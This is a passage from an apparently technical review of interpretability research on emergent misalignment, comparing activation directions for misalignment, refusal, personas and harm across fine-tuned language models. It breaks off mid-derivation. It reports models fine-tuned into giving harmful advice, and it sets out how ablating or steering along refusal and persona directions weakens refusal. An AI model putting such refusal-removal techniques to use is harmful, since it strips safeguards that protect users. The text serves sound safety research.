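The random controls are fairly weak. A random four-dimensional subspace contains about 0.08% of an activation's squared length on average, so removing it should change little. The persona subspace may contain far more, and Nadaf did not run a control that removed the same share. Removing the style or topic subspace would be a useful test. The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow task: adherence to the bad advice fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf therefore can't tell whether the intervention removed a structure specific to misalignment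 or the ability to represent any bad character.

Removing the persona subspace still reduced misalignment to zero after the subspace was made perpendicular to a direction for the model's normal assistant character. This rules out one alternative explanation, that the original removal worked by disrupting the assistant, which it might have done because the subspace and the assistant direction overlap at a mean cosine of 0.565.

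All of this evidence comes from one model, and other models may behave differently. According to Nadaf, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open-weight models.

### Changing the format changes the direction

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* provides the clearest evidence against a universal direction. It compares directions for harmful behaviour in fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct. It also rewrites some datasets to separate format from content. For example, it turns bad medical advice about donating blood into a computer function that applies the same wrong rule. The table gives the mean cosines across layers.

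| Training data compared | Base model | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and the same advice as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Financial advice and insecure code | Olmo | 0.18 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | -0.04 |
| Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | Qwen | -0.12 |

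Rewriting the medical advice as code gave a cosine of only 0.46 with the original, lower than the cosine between medical advice and a taste for out-of-tune recorder solos. Format can matter more than subject. Noise may explain part of the drop, because changing the format roughly halved the misalignment rate on average, which left fewer misaligned answers for estimating a direction. But noise pulls cosines towards zero, so it would not explain why the last pair's cosine was negative at every layer, from -0.31 to -0.06.

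Ablation on the Olmo model also suggests that the medical and insecure-code models do not depend on a single misalignment direction. Ablating the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, while ablating the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. If both models depended on one direction, both ablations should have reduced misalignment.

The paper's alternative explanation is that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned model gave less harmful answers to prompts whose activations in the original model were further from the average training prompt, with a mean rank correlation of -0.73. Instructing the original model to be evil produced no consistent correlation; it averaged -0.08 over four models and ranged from -0.66 to 0.69. This difference counts against treating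 emergent misalignment as a simple switch to an evil persona, though fine-tuning could still activate a persona more strongly on some prompts than on others.

Fine-tuning can also cause much narrower misbehaviour, on prompts similar to the training data. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four models on advice that was appropriate in its setting, such as selecting farm animals by sex. The rate of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality among people rose from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, it stayed at or below 2%. The training and evaluation questions had similar activations in the original models, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar ways. A model can thus give many misaligned answers in one domain without acquiring the broad misalignment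 that a common direction is supposed to explain.

### Six directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

Six fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have served as evidence for an even stronger claim, that different kinds of misalignment have independent mechanisms. One group trained three of the models, on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and another researcher independently trained a second medical model. Of the other two, one was trained on malicious answers and the other on helpful answers full of profanity. Each direction is the difference between mean activations on harmful and neutral prompts, taken at the layer where steering worked best.

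The cosine similarity was 0.853 between the two medical directions, 0.746 between the financial and sports directions, and 0.412 between the profanity and malicious directions. It was -0.235 between the profanity direction and the first medical direction. The angle between the average of the two medical directions and the average of the profanity and malicious directions was 100.2 degrees.

One argument for independence is that the medical direction's projection onto the plane of the profanity and malicious directions has a length of only 0.236, so about 94% of its squared length lies outside. For a random direction at width 4,096, however, the typical length would be

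$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{4096}} = 0.022.$$

The measured projection is about ten times the typical length under the uniform null, which is strong evidence under that null that the directions are related. Under a wider null with a participation ratio of 50, the typical length would be $\sqrt{2/50}$, or 0.2, so the measured length would be unremarkable. The directions could then be unrelated, and the result would not be evidence of anything specific to misalignment. Under either null, a short projection is not evidence that the mechanisms are separate.

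Directions with a common core can still have negative cosines. The vectors $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$ have the same first coordinate, but their cosine is -0.6 because their second coordinates are larger and have opposite signs. Models fine-tuned on profanity and on medical misinformation could likewise share a tendency to ignore the user's interests but differ more strongly in tone.

The write-up of these results also contradicts itself, first reporting a dominant shared component that explains 60% to 80% of the similarity structure and later concluding that there is no shared core. Its steering results don't suggest complete independence, because the profanity and malicious directions were 57% to 64% effective on the models trained on bad advice, although transfer the other way was only 12% to 15% effective.

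The cosine of 0.853 comes from separate training runs by different people, so it gives a rough idea of how well a direction can replicate. The cosine between financial and sports advice is not far below it, at 0.746. Independent estimation errors alone are unlikely to explain the negative cosines with profanity. These suggest that the directions differ systematically, but it is unclear whether they differ in misalignment or in style.

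### Shared attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir asked whether different fine-tunes also use the same components. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the medical, financial and sports datasets and computed a misalignment direction for each model. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original. They ranked a head highly if its copied output moved the activation at layer 23 towards the fine-tune's misalignment direction.

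Of the 368 heads they tested, three were in the top five for all three models. Three random sets of five would have 0.001 heads in common on average. The heads near layer 23 have the most direct influence on that layer, but even among the 96 heads in layers 17 to 22, where all the top heads were, the expected number is 0.014.

However, the medical model wrote all the aligned and misaligned responses used to compute the three directions. Because the three models were given the same texts and started from the same weights, their directions would probably have been similar even if fine-tuning had changed each model differently. The original model might have given much the same direction on these texts. Ranking heads against three similar directions also makes the same heads more likely to rank highest.

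The generation experiment avoids part of this problem because it measures the models' own new answers. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model and compared the effect with that of doing the same to ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
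|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The effect was smallest in the medical model, which wrote the responses. If the method worked only on the model that wrote them, the effect should have been largest there. In a further test, the researchers transplanted the outputs of the three common heads from one fine-tune to another. On average, the transplants recovered 59% to 119% of those heads' original effect on the preference for misaligned responses. This suggests that the heads' outputs are partly interchangeable across fine-tunes, but the test again used responses from the medical model, and both experiments covered only nine prompts. Having heads in common also does not imply that the models share a single direction, because one head can write different vectors into the residual stream.

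### What could reconcile the findings?

The choice of training data explains much of the disagreement. Most of these studies use medical, financial and sports datasets that come from one research group and have the same advice-seeking format, so the high cosines they produce in different studies are not independent evidence of a universal direction. The legal and security models of Weckauff and colleagues extend the agreement, but only to other kinds of advice. The low and negative cosines mostly involve code or profanity.

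Most of the results would fit if each dataset's direction were the sum of a part common to all the datasets and a part specific to that dataset. If the directions have equal length and the specific parts are perpendicular to each other and to the common part, the cosine between two directions equals the common part's share of the squared length. That share would be 77% for medical and financial advice in Olmo, but only 18% for financial advice and insecure code. The negative cosines require specific parts that point in partly opposite directions, and no published measurement separates the specific parts from the common part.

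Models described as misaligned may also misbehave in different ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in how often they showed each kind. If one model mostly deceives and another mostly gives dangerous advice, directions computed from each model's own answers should differ, even if both models represent deception and danger identically.

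The choice of text can affect how similar the directions look. Haseeb and Tahir used the same responses for every model, which makes agreement more likely. Weckauff and colleagues used each model's own answers, so differences in behaviour can lower the cosine. The Llama directions contrast prompts instead of answers, so they may reflect how a model represents harmful requests more than how it misbehaves. If all six models processed the same neutral prompts, the shared baseline would tend to raise their cosines, which makes the negative values harder to dismiss.

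Differences between models and layers may explain some of the remaining variation in the cosines. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found a cosine near zero between the medical-advice and insecure-code directions in Olmo, but the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers less than 5% of the time. Haseeb and Tahir's fine-tuned models gave them 27% to 35% of the time on a broad set of prompts. The Llama directions came from slightly different layers, which could have lowered their cosines, while Weckauff and colleagues averaged theirs across layers. A direct test would fine-tune one model on the same harmful content in several formats, with a harmless version of each. It would then compare all the resulting directions at the same layers, first on common texts and then on each model's own answers.

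## How do refusal, persona and toxicity directions lie relative to one another?

Directions for a compliant persona and for refusal are close to perpendicular, with a slightly negative cosine similarity, in the two chat models where researchers have compared them. Directions for harmfulness and refusal can be nearly parallel or nearly perpendicular, depending on where in the prompt researchers measure them. There is less evidence about toxicity, which researchers have compared with sarcasm and insecure code more often than with refusal.

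### A compliant persona and refusal

Zhong and Li compared three directions at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The compliant-persona direction contrasts instructions to answer every question fully with instructions to be evasive. The refusal direction contrasts 450 harmful prompts with 450 harmless ones. The assistant axis contrasts the model's default character with other roles it can play.

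The cosine between the persona and refusal directions was -0.180 in Llama and -0.279 in Qwen. Their cosines with the assistant axis were smaller, between 0.06 and 0.13 in absolute value. As a control, Zhong and Li drew one random vector for each model, and its cosines with the three directions were below 0.045 in absolute value.

They call the persona and refusal directions approximately orthogonal in the main text and anti-correlated in the appendix. Both descriptions fit the numbers. The angle is 100 degrees in Llama and 106 degrees in Qwen, so only 3% and 8% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. But "approximately orthogonal" omits that the cosine was negative in both models at every listed layer from the third onwards. It also obscures a side effect that may matter, which is that steering along the persona direction moves the activation backwards along the refusal direction,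 by 18% of the step in Llama and 28% in Qwen.

Calling two directions "anti-correlated" gives the sign of their cosine but not how small the overlap is. It also suggests that one reading tends to fall as the other rises across texts, which the cosine doesn't measure.

Neither description shows whether the cosines exceed chance. Both cosines are far outside the range expected for uniformly random directions, but they are within two standard deviations of zero if the participation ratio is 50. Comparing against one random vector can't distinguish between these cases, because that vector is drawn from the uniform distribution.

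The prompts probably account for some of the opposition between the persona and refusal directions. Several evasive-side instructions tell the model to refuse, so the persona direction partly represents compliance minus refusal. Although the cosine was less negative than one might expect from such prompts, intervening on the persona direction strongly affected refusal in both models.

### Harmfulness and refusal

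The cosine may be small partly because the usual refusal direction also represents harmfulness. Separating refusal from harmfulness requires harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* sorts prompts into four groups by whether the model should refuse and whether it does.

Let $\mu_{HR}$ and $\mu_{HC}$ be the mean activations on harmful prompts that the model refuses and complies with, and $\mu_{BR}$ and $\mu_{BC}$ the same for benign prompts. One can then define a harm direction $h$ that holds the response fixed and a refusal direction $r$ that holds harmfulness fixed:

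$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{HR} - \mu_{BR}) + (\mu_{HC} - \mu_{BC})\big], \qquad r = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_{HR} - \mu_{HC}) + (\mu_{BR} - \mu_{BC})\big].$$

Adding them gives

$$h + r = \mu_{HR} - \mu_{BC},$$

which is the usual refusal direction for a model that makes no mistakes. If $h$ and $r$ are perpendicular and equally long, the usual direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each. A persona direction with a cosine of -0.4 with $r$ and 0 with $h$ would then have a cosine of only -0.28 with the usual direction.

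Published estimates of the angle between harmfulness and refusal differ. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, studied eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Their harm direction contrasts harmful with benign requests, and their refusal direction contrasts refused with answered requests among the harmful ones. They measured both just before the first token of the reply, at the deepest layer they examined. Where they could estimate both directions, the cosine between them was 0.76 to 0.97 times the highest value possible given the directions' reliability.

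*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and calls them near-orthogonal. It takes the harm direction at the instruction token, where the model has processed the request, and the refusal direction later, where the model determines how to respond. Average readings along the harm direction were five standard deviations apart for harmful and harmless requests, so the direction was not just noise.

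The difference in token position probably explains much of the disagreement. By the last token before the reply, the model may have combined its assessment of the request with its decision to refuse. The way requests were split into refused and answered groups may also raise the cosines that Rodríguez and colleagues found. In their data, refusal became more likely as the harm reading rose, especially when the model could call tools, so refused requests tended to have higher harm readings than answered ones. This difference pulls the refusal direction towards the harm direction. Comparing refused and answered requests with similar harm readings would reduce the effect.

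Rodríguez and colleagues also extracted the harm direction twice from the same requests, once in ordinary conversation and once with tools available. The cosine between the two versions ranged from 0.22 to 0.71 across the eight models, although directions from separate halves of the requests within one setting had cosines of 0.94 to 0.99. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the two harm directions was 0.22, while the cosine between harm and refusal was 0.78 of its ceiling. By cosine alone, the harm direction was closer to refusal than to the harm direction from the other setting. Each harm direction still separated harmful from benign requests in the other setting, with an AUC between 0.73 and 0.94.

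### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced the assistant axis in *The Assistant Axis*. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. They discarded answers that were out of character, then averaged the activations over the tokens of the rest to get a vector for each role. The axis is the default assistant's average activation minus the average of the vectors for fully adopted roles. Traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the assistant end, and traits such as "enigmatic" and "subversive" lie towards the other.

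Lu and colleagues compared the axis with the first principal component of the role vectors, the direction in which the roles differ most from each other. The cosine was above 0.60 at every layer of all three models and above 0.71 at the middle layer. The default assistant thus differs from the average role in much the same way as the roles differ from each other. But at a cosine of 0.71, about half of the axis's squared length is orthogonal to that component.

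The assistant axis correlates with harmfulness but does not measure it. Roles further from the assistant end tended to produce more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, but the angel and demon roles were about equally far from it and the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis does not seem to measure refusal either. When Lu and colleagues steered the models towards the assistant end, harmful answers became rarer mostly because the models redirected the conversation, and refusals rose only slightly in some models. This fits the small cosines of -0.118 and -0.060 that Zhong and Li found between refusal and the assistant axis in their two smaller models.

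Those small cosines may partly reflect the choice of tokens. Zhong and Li took the persona and refusal directions from the last token of the prompt, but the assistant axis from the model's responses. Collecting activations differently can make directions look unrelated, as with Weckauff and colleagues' directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment. The cosine between refusal and the assistant axis is roughly stable in Llama from layer 8 onwards. In Qwen it changes sign, from 0.078 at layer 12 to -0.089 at layer 26, although Zhong and Li describe the cosine as stable across layers.

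### Cosines between personality traits

Zhong and Li credit Chen and colleagues (2025) with extracting directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy. *PERSONA* (2026) reports cosines between vectors for more ordinary traits: 0.751 for "calm" and "dependable", 0.635 for "outgoing" and "careless", and -0.714 for "calm" and "careless". It attributes these values to linguistic patterns and cultural stereotypes in the training text, such as the idea that outgoing people are impulsive.

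These cosines are not independent. Given the two that involve "calm", the inequality for three vectors means the cosine of "dependable" and "careless" must be negative, between -1.00 and -0.07.

High cosines are also common among persona vectors in general. In Lu and colleagues' models, between 4 and 19 principal components were enough to account for 70% of the variance among the role vectors. If $k$ components hold 70% of the variance, then

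$$\mathrm{PR} \le \frac{k}{0.7^2},$$

which is about 8 for $k = 4$ and 39 for $k = 19$. The cosine between two randomly chosen roles, after subtracting the average role, would have a standard deviation of at least roughly 0.35 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. If trait vectors are as concentrated as the role vectors in the first case, a cosine of 0.635 is less than two standard deviations from zero. It could then reflect the few broad dimensions along which all personas vary, without any specific link between being outgoing and being careless. Comparing each cosine with the distribution over all pairs of traits would show which pairs stand out.

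*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) compares a sycophancy vector with vectors for the six traits of the HEXACO personality model in small Llama and Qwen models. In preliminary results, sycophancy was closest to extraversion and had little or no relation to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. It also correlated notably with honesty-humility, which is surprising for a tendency to flatter. The paper suggests that modesty, one part of that trait, may be responsible. Planned follow-up work will use more varied wording so that shared language and style don't entangle the trait vectors.

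Persona vectors don't reduce to single autoencoder features either. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models. The highest cosine between any feature and a persona vector for evil, sycophancy or hallucination was 0.380, so no single feature accounts for more than 14% of a vector's squared length. A feature for elaborate, dramatic prose, which the paper suggests may represent role-playing, was among the ten closest to both evil and hallucination. However, this feature can add at most $0.38^2$, or 0.14, to the cosine between those two vectors, so any greater similarity would have to come from other components.

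### The toxic persona feature

The "toxic persona" that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o is an autoencoder feature, not a difference between toxic and non-toxic text. They selected it for its effect on misalignment and named it after the passages that activate it most, which are often quotations from morally questionable characters. It also activates strongly on jailbreak prompts that assign the model a persona. Its vector may therefore differ considerably from a toxicity direction extracted from online comments or matched sentences.

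Most of the other nine features that strongly control misalignment involve sarcasm or fiction. To check whether all ten represent the same concept, Wang and colleagues computed the cosines between their decoder vectors. The ten were significantly more similar to one another than random features are, but far from identical. The four most similar were about sarcastic advice, satire, sarcasm in fiction, and descriptions of "what not to do".

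Random features are a better null than random vectors because they come from the same autoencoder. But most of them are probably unrelated to tone or character, so they are still a weak baseline. Features for harmless humour or fiction would test whether the similarity is specific to misalignment.

Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with the satire feature increased factual errors. Similar vectors can therefore produce different kinds of misbehaviour even when they all raise the same overall misalignment score.

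*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found persona features that control emergent misalignment in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents about villainous characters, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers with the same content did. The topic a feature is named after may therefore only partly determine whether training data causes emergent misalignment.

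### Insecure code and toxic replies

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that training on insecure code erodes a model's earlier safety training instead of creating new behaviour. If one internal mechanism suppresses both insecure code and toxic text, weakening it for code could also make the model more toxic. To look for such a mechanism, Giordani ran examples of both through Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and its instruction-tuned version, then subtracted the base model's final-layer activations from the tuned model's. These vectors show how instruction tuning changed the processing of each dataset, not how a model fine-tuned on insecure code differs from one fine-tuned on toxic text.

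Singular value decomposition gave the main directions of each set of differences. The second direction for insecure code closely matched the first for toxic replies. Giordani interprets this as a shared alignment direction, and argues that the match is unlikely to be trivial because the direction does not rank first in both datasets.

The order of singular vectors can't support that argument, because it depends on how strongly each direction appears in a dataset. Suppose instruction tuning changes every text along the same two perpendicular directions, $s_1$ and $s_2$. If $s_1$ is stronger for code and $s_2$ is stronger for toxic replies, the second singular vector for code matches the first for toxic replies exactly, even though the change isn't specific to safety.

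When two singular values are nearly equal, even the vectors themselves are unstable. If the squared singular values are 1.01 and 0.99, a disturbance of 0.01 in the off-diagonal entries of

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns both vectors by 22.5 degrees. The plane they span does not move. Comparing the subspaces by their principal angles avoids both problems, provided that the cut-off doesn't fall between two nearly equal singular values.

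Giordani does not mention subtracting the average difference before the decomposition, so the leading vectors may mostly represent the average effect of instruction tuning. That effect could be much the same on harmless text. In a related analysis, the average shift from the base model to the tuned one behaved similarly across harmful and harmless datasets, including programming exercises and factual questions. Adding a harmless dataset to the comparison of singular vectors would show whether the match is specific to harmful content.

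As a control, Giordani kept the toxic requests but replaced the harmful replies with refusals. The strongest positive match between code and toxic replies became the most negative one between code and refusals. Giordani takes this as further evidence that the direction plays a role in alignment. However, the change of sign is hard to interpret because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so a cosine near -1 can become one near 1 without any change in the data.

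Researchers could make the control informative by fixing the orientation of each singular vector $v_i$, for example by choosing its sign so that the average difference $\bar r$ has a positive projection on it, $\bar r^{\top}v_i > 0$. A negative cosine would then mean that instruction tuning moves the activations for insecure code and for refusals in opposite directions along that axis. This works only if the projection is clearly nonzero. Otherwise they need an outside reference, such as the difference between the average activations on toxic replies and on refusals.

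### How the published values compare

The table lists the main comparisons. A dash marks a detail that the source does not state alongside the value.

| Pair | Model and layer | Extraction method | Value | Null | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant persona and refusal | Llama-3.1-8B / Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | Differences in means, last prompt token | -0.180 / -0.279 | One random vector, below 0.045 | Zhong and Li |
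| Compliant persona and assistant axis | Same | Differences in means, prompt and response tokens | 0.100 / 0.127 | Same | Zhong and Li |
| Refusal and assistant axis | Same | Same | -0.118 / -0.060 | Same | Zhong and Li |
| Assistant axis and first role component | Three models, middle layer | Difference in means and principal component | Above 0.71 | — | Lu and colleagues |
| Harm and refusal | Up to eight models, deepest layer examined | Differences in means, last token before reply | 0.76–0.97 of ceiling | — | Rodríguez and colleagues |
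| Harm and refusal | GPT-OSS, layer — | Directions from instruction and decision tokens | 0.16 | — | *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* |
| Calm and dependable | — | Persona vectors | 0.751 | — | *PERSONA* |
| Ten misalignment features | GPT-4o, middle layer | Autoencoder decoder vectors | Higher than null (plotted) | Random features | Wang and colleagues |
| Insecure code (second vector) and toxic replies (first vector) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, final layer | Singular vectors of tuned minus base activations | High (plotted) | — | Giordani |

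The values can't be used to rank the pairs by how closely the concepts are related, because the methods differ and none of the nulls repeats the extraction with unrelated concepts. The table also has no cosine between a toxicity direction and a refusal direction from the same model. Models often refuse requests for toxic text, so a toxicity direction extracted from prompts could include refusal for that reason alone. A direction extracted from matched toxic and non-toxic sentences, with no request to refuse, would be less likely to include it. The cosines of that direction with $h$ and $r$ at the same layer would show whether toxicity is closer to the model's recognition of harm or to its tendency to refuse.

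## Do angles predict what happens when a model is steered?

Angles predict the side effects of steering only weakly. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues steered three models along directions for about 50 behaviours and measured how 67 behaviours changed. The cosine similarity between two directions accounted for at most 19% of the variation in these side effects. A model's later layers respond much more strongly to some directions than to others, so perpendicular directions can have the same effect and nearly parallel ones can have different effects.

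### How a step becomes an effect

Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is the sum of two coordinates, $x_1 + x_2$. The vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are perpendicular, but equal steps along either raise the sum by the same amount. More generally, let $g$ be the gradient of some output, which gives the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. A small step $\alpha v$ changes the output by $\alpha\,g^{\top}v$. Two steering vectors of equal length therefore have the same effect on the output whenever they have the same cosine with $g$, whatever the angle between them.

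A high cosine doesn't guarantee similar effects either. If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.95, the second has a component of length $\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 0.31$ perpendicular to the first. For example, if the vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.95, 0.31)$ and the output is $x_1 - 10x_2$, a unit step along the first vector raises the output by 1, while a unit step along the second lowers it by about 2.2. Opposite effects like these can easily occur in a wide model, where a steering vector may have only a small cosine with $g$. If the first vector's cosine with $g$ is 0.1, then by the inequality for three vectors, the second vector's cosine with $g$ can be anywhere from -0.22 to 0.41.

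The same reasoning applies to a side effect on another concept. Let $w$ be the direction along which a researcher reads that concept at a later layer. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a small step $\alpha v$ arrives at the later layer unchanged, together with whatever it has altered in the outputs of the layers in between. If a matrix $A$ describes those alterations, the reading changes by

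$$\alpha\,(w^{\top}v + w^{\top}Av).$$

The cosine between $w$ and $v$, together with their lengths, determines the first term, but it gives no information about the second. If the directions are perpendicular, the first term is zero, but the second can still be large. Swapping the roles of two concepts leaves the first term the same but generally changes the second, because $A$ is not symmetric. Steering one concept can therefore affect another much more than steering the other affects it, even if the later layers respond linearly. For large steps, the later layers don't respond linearly, and $A$ changes with the size of the step.

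### Different vectors with similar effects

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a steering vector can never be uniquely determined from a model's behaviour. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores with respect to the activation at one layer. Adding $\alpha v$ to that activation changes the scores by about $\alpha Jv$. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v + v_0$ has the same effect as $v$, although the angle between them can be large. $J$ differs from prompt to prompt, so $v_0$ would have to satisfy the equation for every prompt. But in practice, steering vectors would be ambiguous even if $Jv_0$ were only small.

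To test this, they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for five traits, including formality and politeness. Adding a random perpendicular unit vector to the steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which is negligible by the usual convention. However, the result depends on the length of the original steering vector. If that length was 5, for instance, the added vector would have turned the steering vector by only 11 degrees.

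A second test compared vectors from two extraction methods, the difference in means and the first principal component. Their cosines ranged from -0.54 to 0.32, yet the scores they produced never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Both tests compare one steered model with another, so the differences would also be small if neither vector had much effect. This is hard to dismiss for the pair with a cosine of -0.54, since both vectors were supposed to change sentiment.

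### Eight hundred perpendicular vectors for writing code

In a 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a model of width 2,048, a researcher began with a vector of length 7 that made the model answer in Python when added at layer 8. He then searched for other vectors that produced nearly the same average activation at layer 16, requiring each to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of these vectors made the model write code, mostly in Python.

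One proposed explanation was that the model has a single "true" code direction, and that all the vectors have a moderate cosine with it, such as 0.3. Bessel's inequality rules this out. If $u_1, \dots, u_n$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $c$ is any other unit vector, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i^{\top}c)^2 \le 1.$$

The squared cosines between $c$ and a set of perpendicular vectors sum to at most 1, so at most 11 of them can have a cosine of 0.3 with $c$. For 800 such vectors, the root-mean-square cosine is at most $1/\sqrt{800}$, or 0.035, which is only slightly above the 0.022 expected for random directions at this width.

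A single code direction $c$ could still be responsible if a very small step along it were enough. The new vectors had a length of about 20, and the original researcher found that the model stopped writing code when he shortened them to 7. At full length, a vector with a cosine of 0.035 moves the activation by only 0.7 along $c$. If the component along $c$ is all that matters, a step of 0.7 directly along $c$, a tenth of the original vector's length, should make the model write code. About one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should also work, since they would move the activation at least that far along $c$. The experiment did not test either prediction.

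Averaging the vectors gives some evidence against this explanation. The average of 20 vectors has the same component along $c$ as a typical vector in the set, but because the vectors are perpendicular, its length is only $20/\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. If only the component along $c$ mattered, steering with the average should still produce code, but it did not. The model produced code again when the researcher scaled the average back up to the length of a single vector. The length of the whole vector therefore seems to matter, which suggests a nonlinear effect. Normalisation could be part of the reason, because when the next layer rescales the total, a long steering vector shrinks the rest of the activation.

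People who discussed the result suggested other explanations. The model might store a common concept like code redundantly, though 800 copies seems excessive. Each vector might instead promote a different word that often begins a program, after which the model continues in code. Or the vectors might be so long that they push the activations far outside their normal range, where an optimiser can find many ways to get the same result. The vectors also worked on prompts not used in the search, so they were not tailored to one prompt, but this doesn't settle which explanation is right.

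The search shows that two vectors with a cosine of zero can produce nearly identical behaviour when used for steering. It doesn't show that the model itself uses hundreds of code directions, because the search was designed to find perpendicular vectors with the same effect.

### Perpendicular refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether ablating one of two perpendicular directions affects the other as the model processes a prompt. They used gradient-based optimisation to find a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means. They then ablated each direction in turn and measured the cosine between the other direction and the activations at the last token of 128 harmful instructions. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either direction changed the other's cosine with the activations in later layers.

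They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, which they call representational independence. Let $x^{(l)}$ be the normal activation at layer $l$, and $x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(u)}$ the activation at that layer when the researcher ablates $u$ throughout the model. Directions $u$ and $v$ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at each of them,

$$\cos\!\big(x^{(l)}, v\big) = \cos\!\big(x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(u)}, v\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\!\big(x^{(l)}, u\big) = \cos\!\big(x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(v)}, u\big).$$

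This criterion requires that removing one direction not change how strongly the activations express the other. Unlike the angle between $u$ and $v$, it depends on what the later layers do. The researchers added a penalty for violating it to their optimisation and found several refusal directions that nearly satisfied it with respect to one another and to the difference in means. Ablating several of these together affected refusal more than ablating one, which suggests that they act through at least partly separate mechanisms.

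Representational independence concerns ablation, so adding one direction might still change the other. Independent directions can also control the same behaviour, as all of these do with refusal.

The same study found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone consists of every nonzero combination of perpendicular basis vectors with non-negative coefficients, and each of these combinations controls refusal. The optimisation tested random combinations as well as the basis vectors, so that directions between the basis vectors would also control refusal. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions in a cone worked poorly, especially in smaller models.

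Two refusal directions from the same cone can have any cosine from 0 to 1. One concept can also strongly influence another even when their directions are weakly aligned. The compliant-persona directions, for example, strongly affected refusal despite being nearly perpendicular to the refusal directions.

### Subspace overlap and the effects of ablation

In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) tested whether the overlap score predicts side effects in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main experiments used five categories of request that models tend to refuse: harmful, copyright-infringing, sexual, deceptive or malicious, and against policy. For each request, they took the last-token activation under an instruction to comply with the request and subtracted the activation under an instruction to follow safety policies.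 They then subtracted the average of these differences from each one and took the main directions in which the results varied.

All the categories involve the same choice between refusing and complying, which could make their subspaces look alike. The researchers measured this choice with the decision margin, the log-probability of the answer "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY". They pooled the differences from all categories, found the two principal components most correlated with the margin, and removed them. They then took the top two components of what remained in each category as its subspace and computed the overlap score between the subspaces of different categories.

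To measure side effects, they ablated one category's subspace and recorded how the decision margin changed on requests from another. The size of the change sometimes depended heavily on which of the two subspaces was ablated. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating the against-policy subspace lowered the margin on harmful requests by 6.71, which reduces the odds of "REFUSE" over "COMPLY" by a factor of about 800. Ablating the harmful subspace lowered the margin on against-policy requests by only 0.21. The overlap score is symmetric (0.22 for this pair), so it can't predict both effects.

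Some algebra shows what overlap leaves out. For simplicity, let single unit vectors $a$ and $b$ represent two categories, let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be typical activations on their requests, and let $g$ be the gradient of the decision margin. Ablating $a$ removes $a(a^{\top}h_B)$ from an activation in category B, and ablating $b$ removes $b(b^{\top}h_A)$ from one in category A. The margins change by approximately

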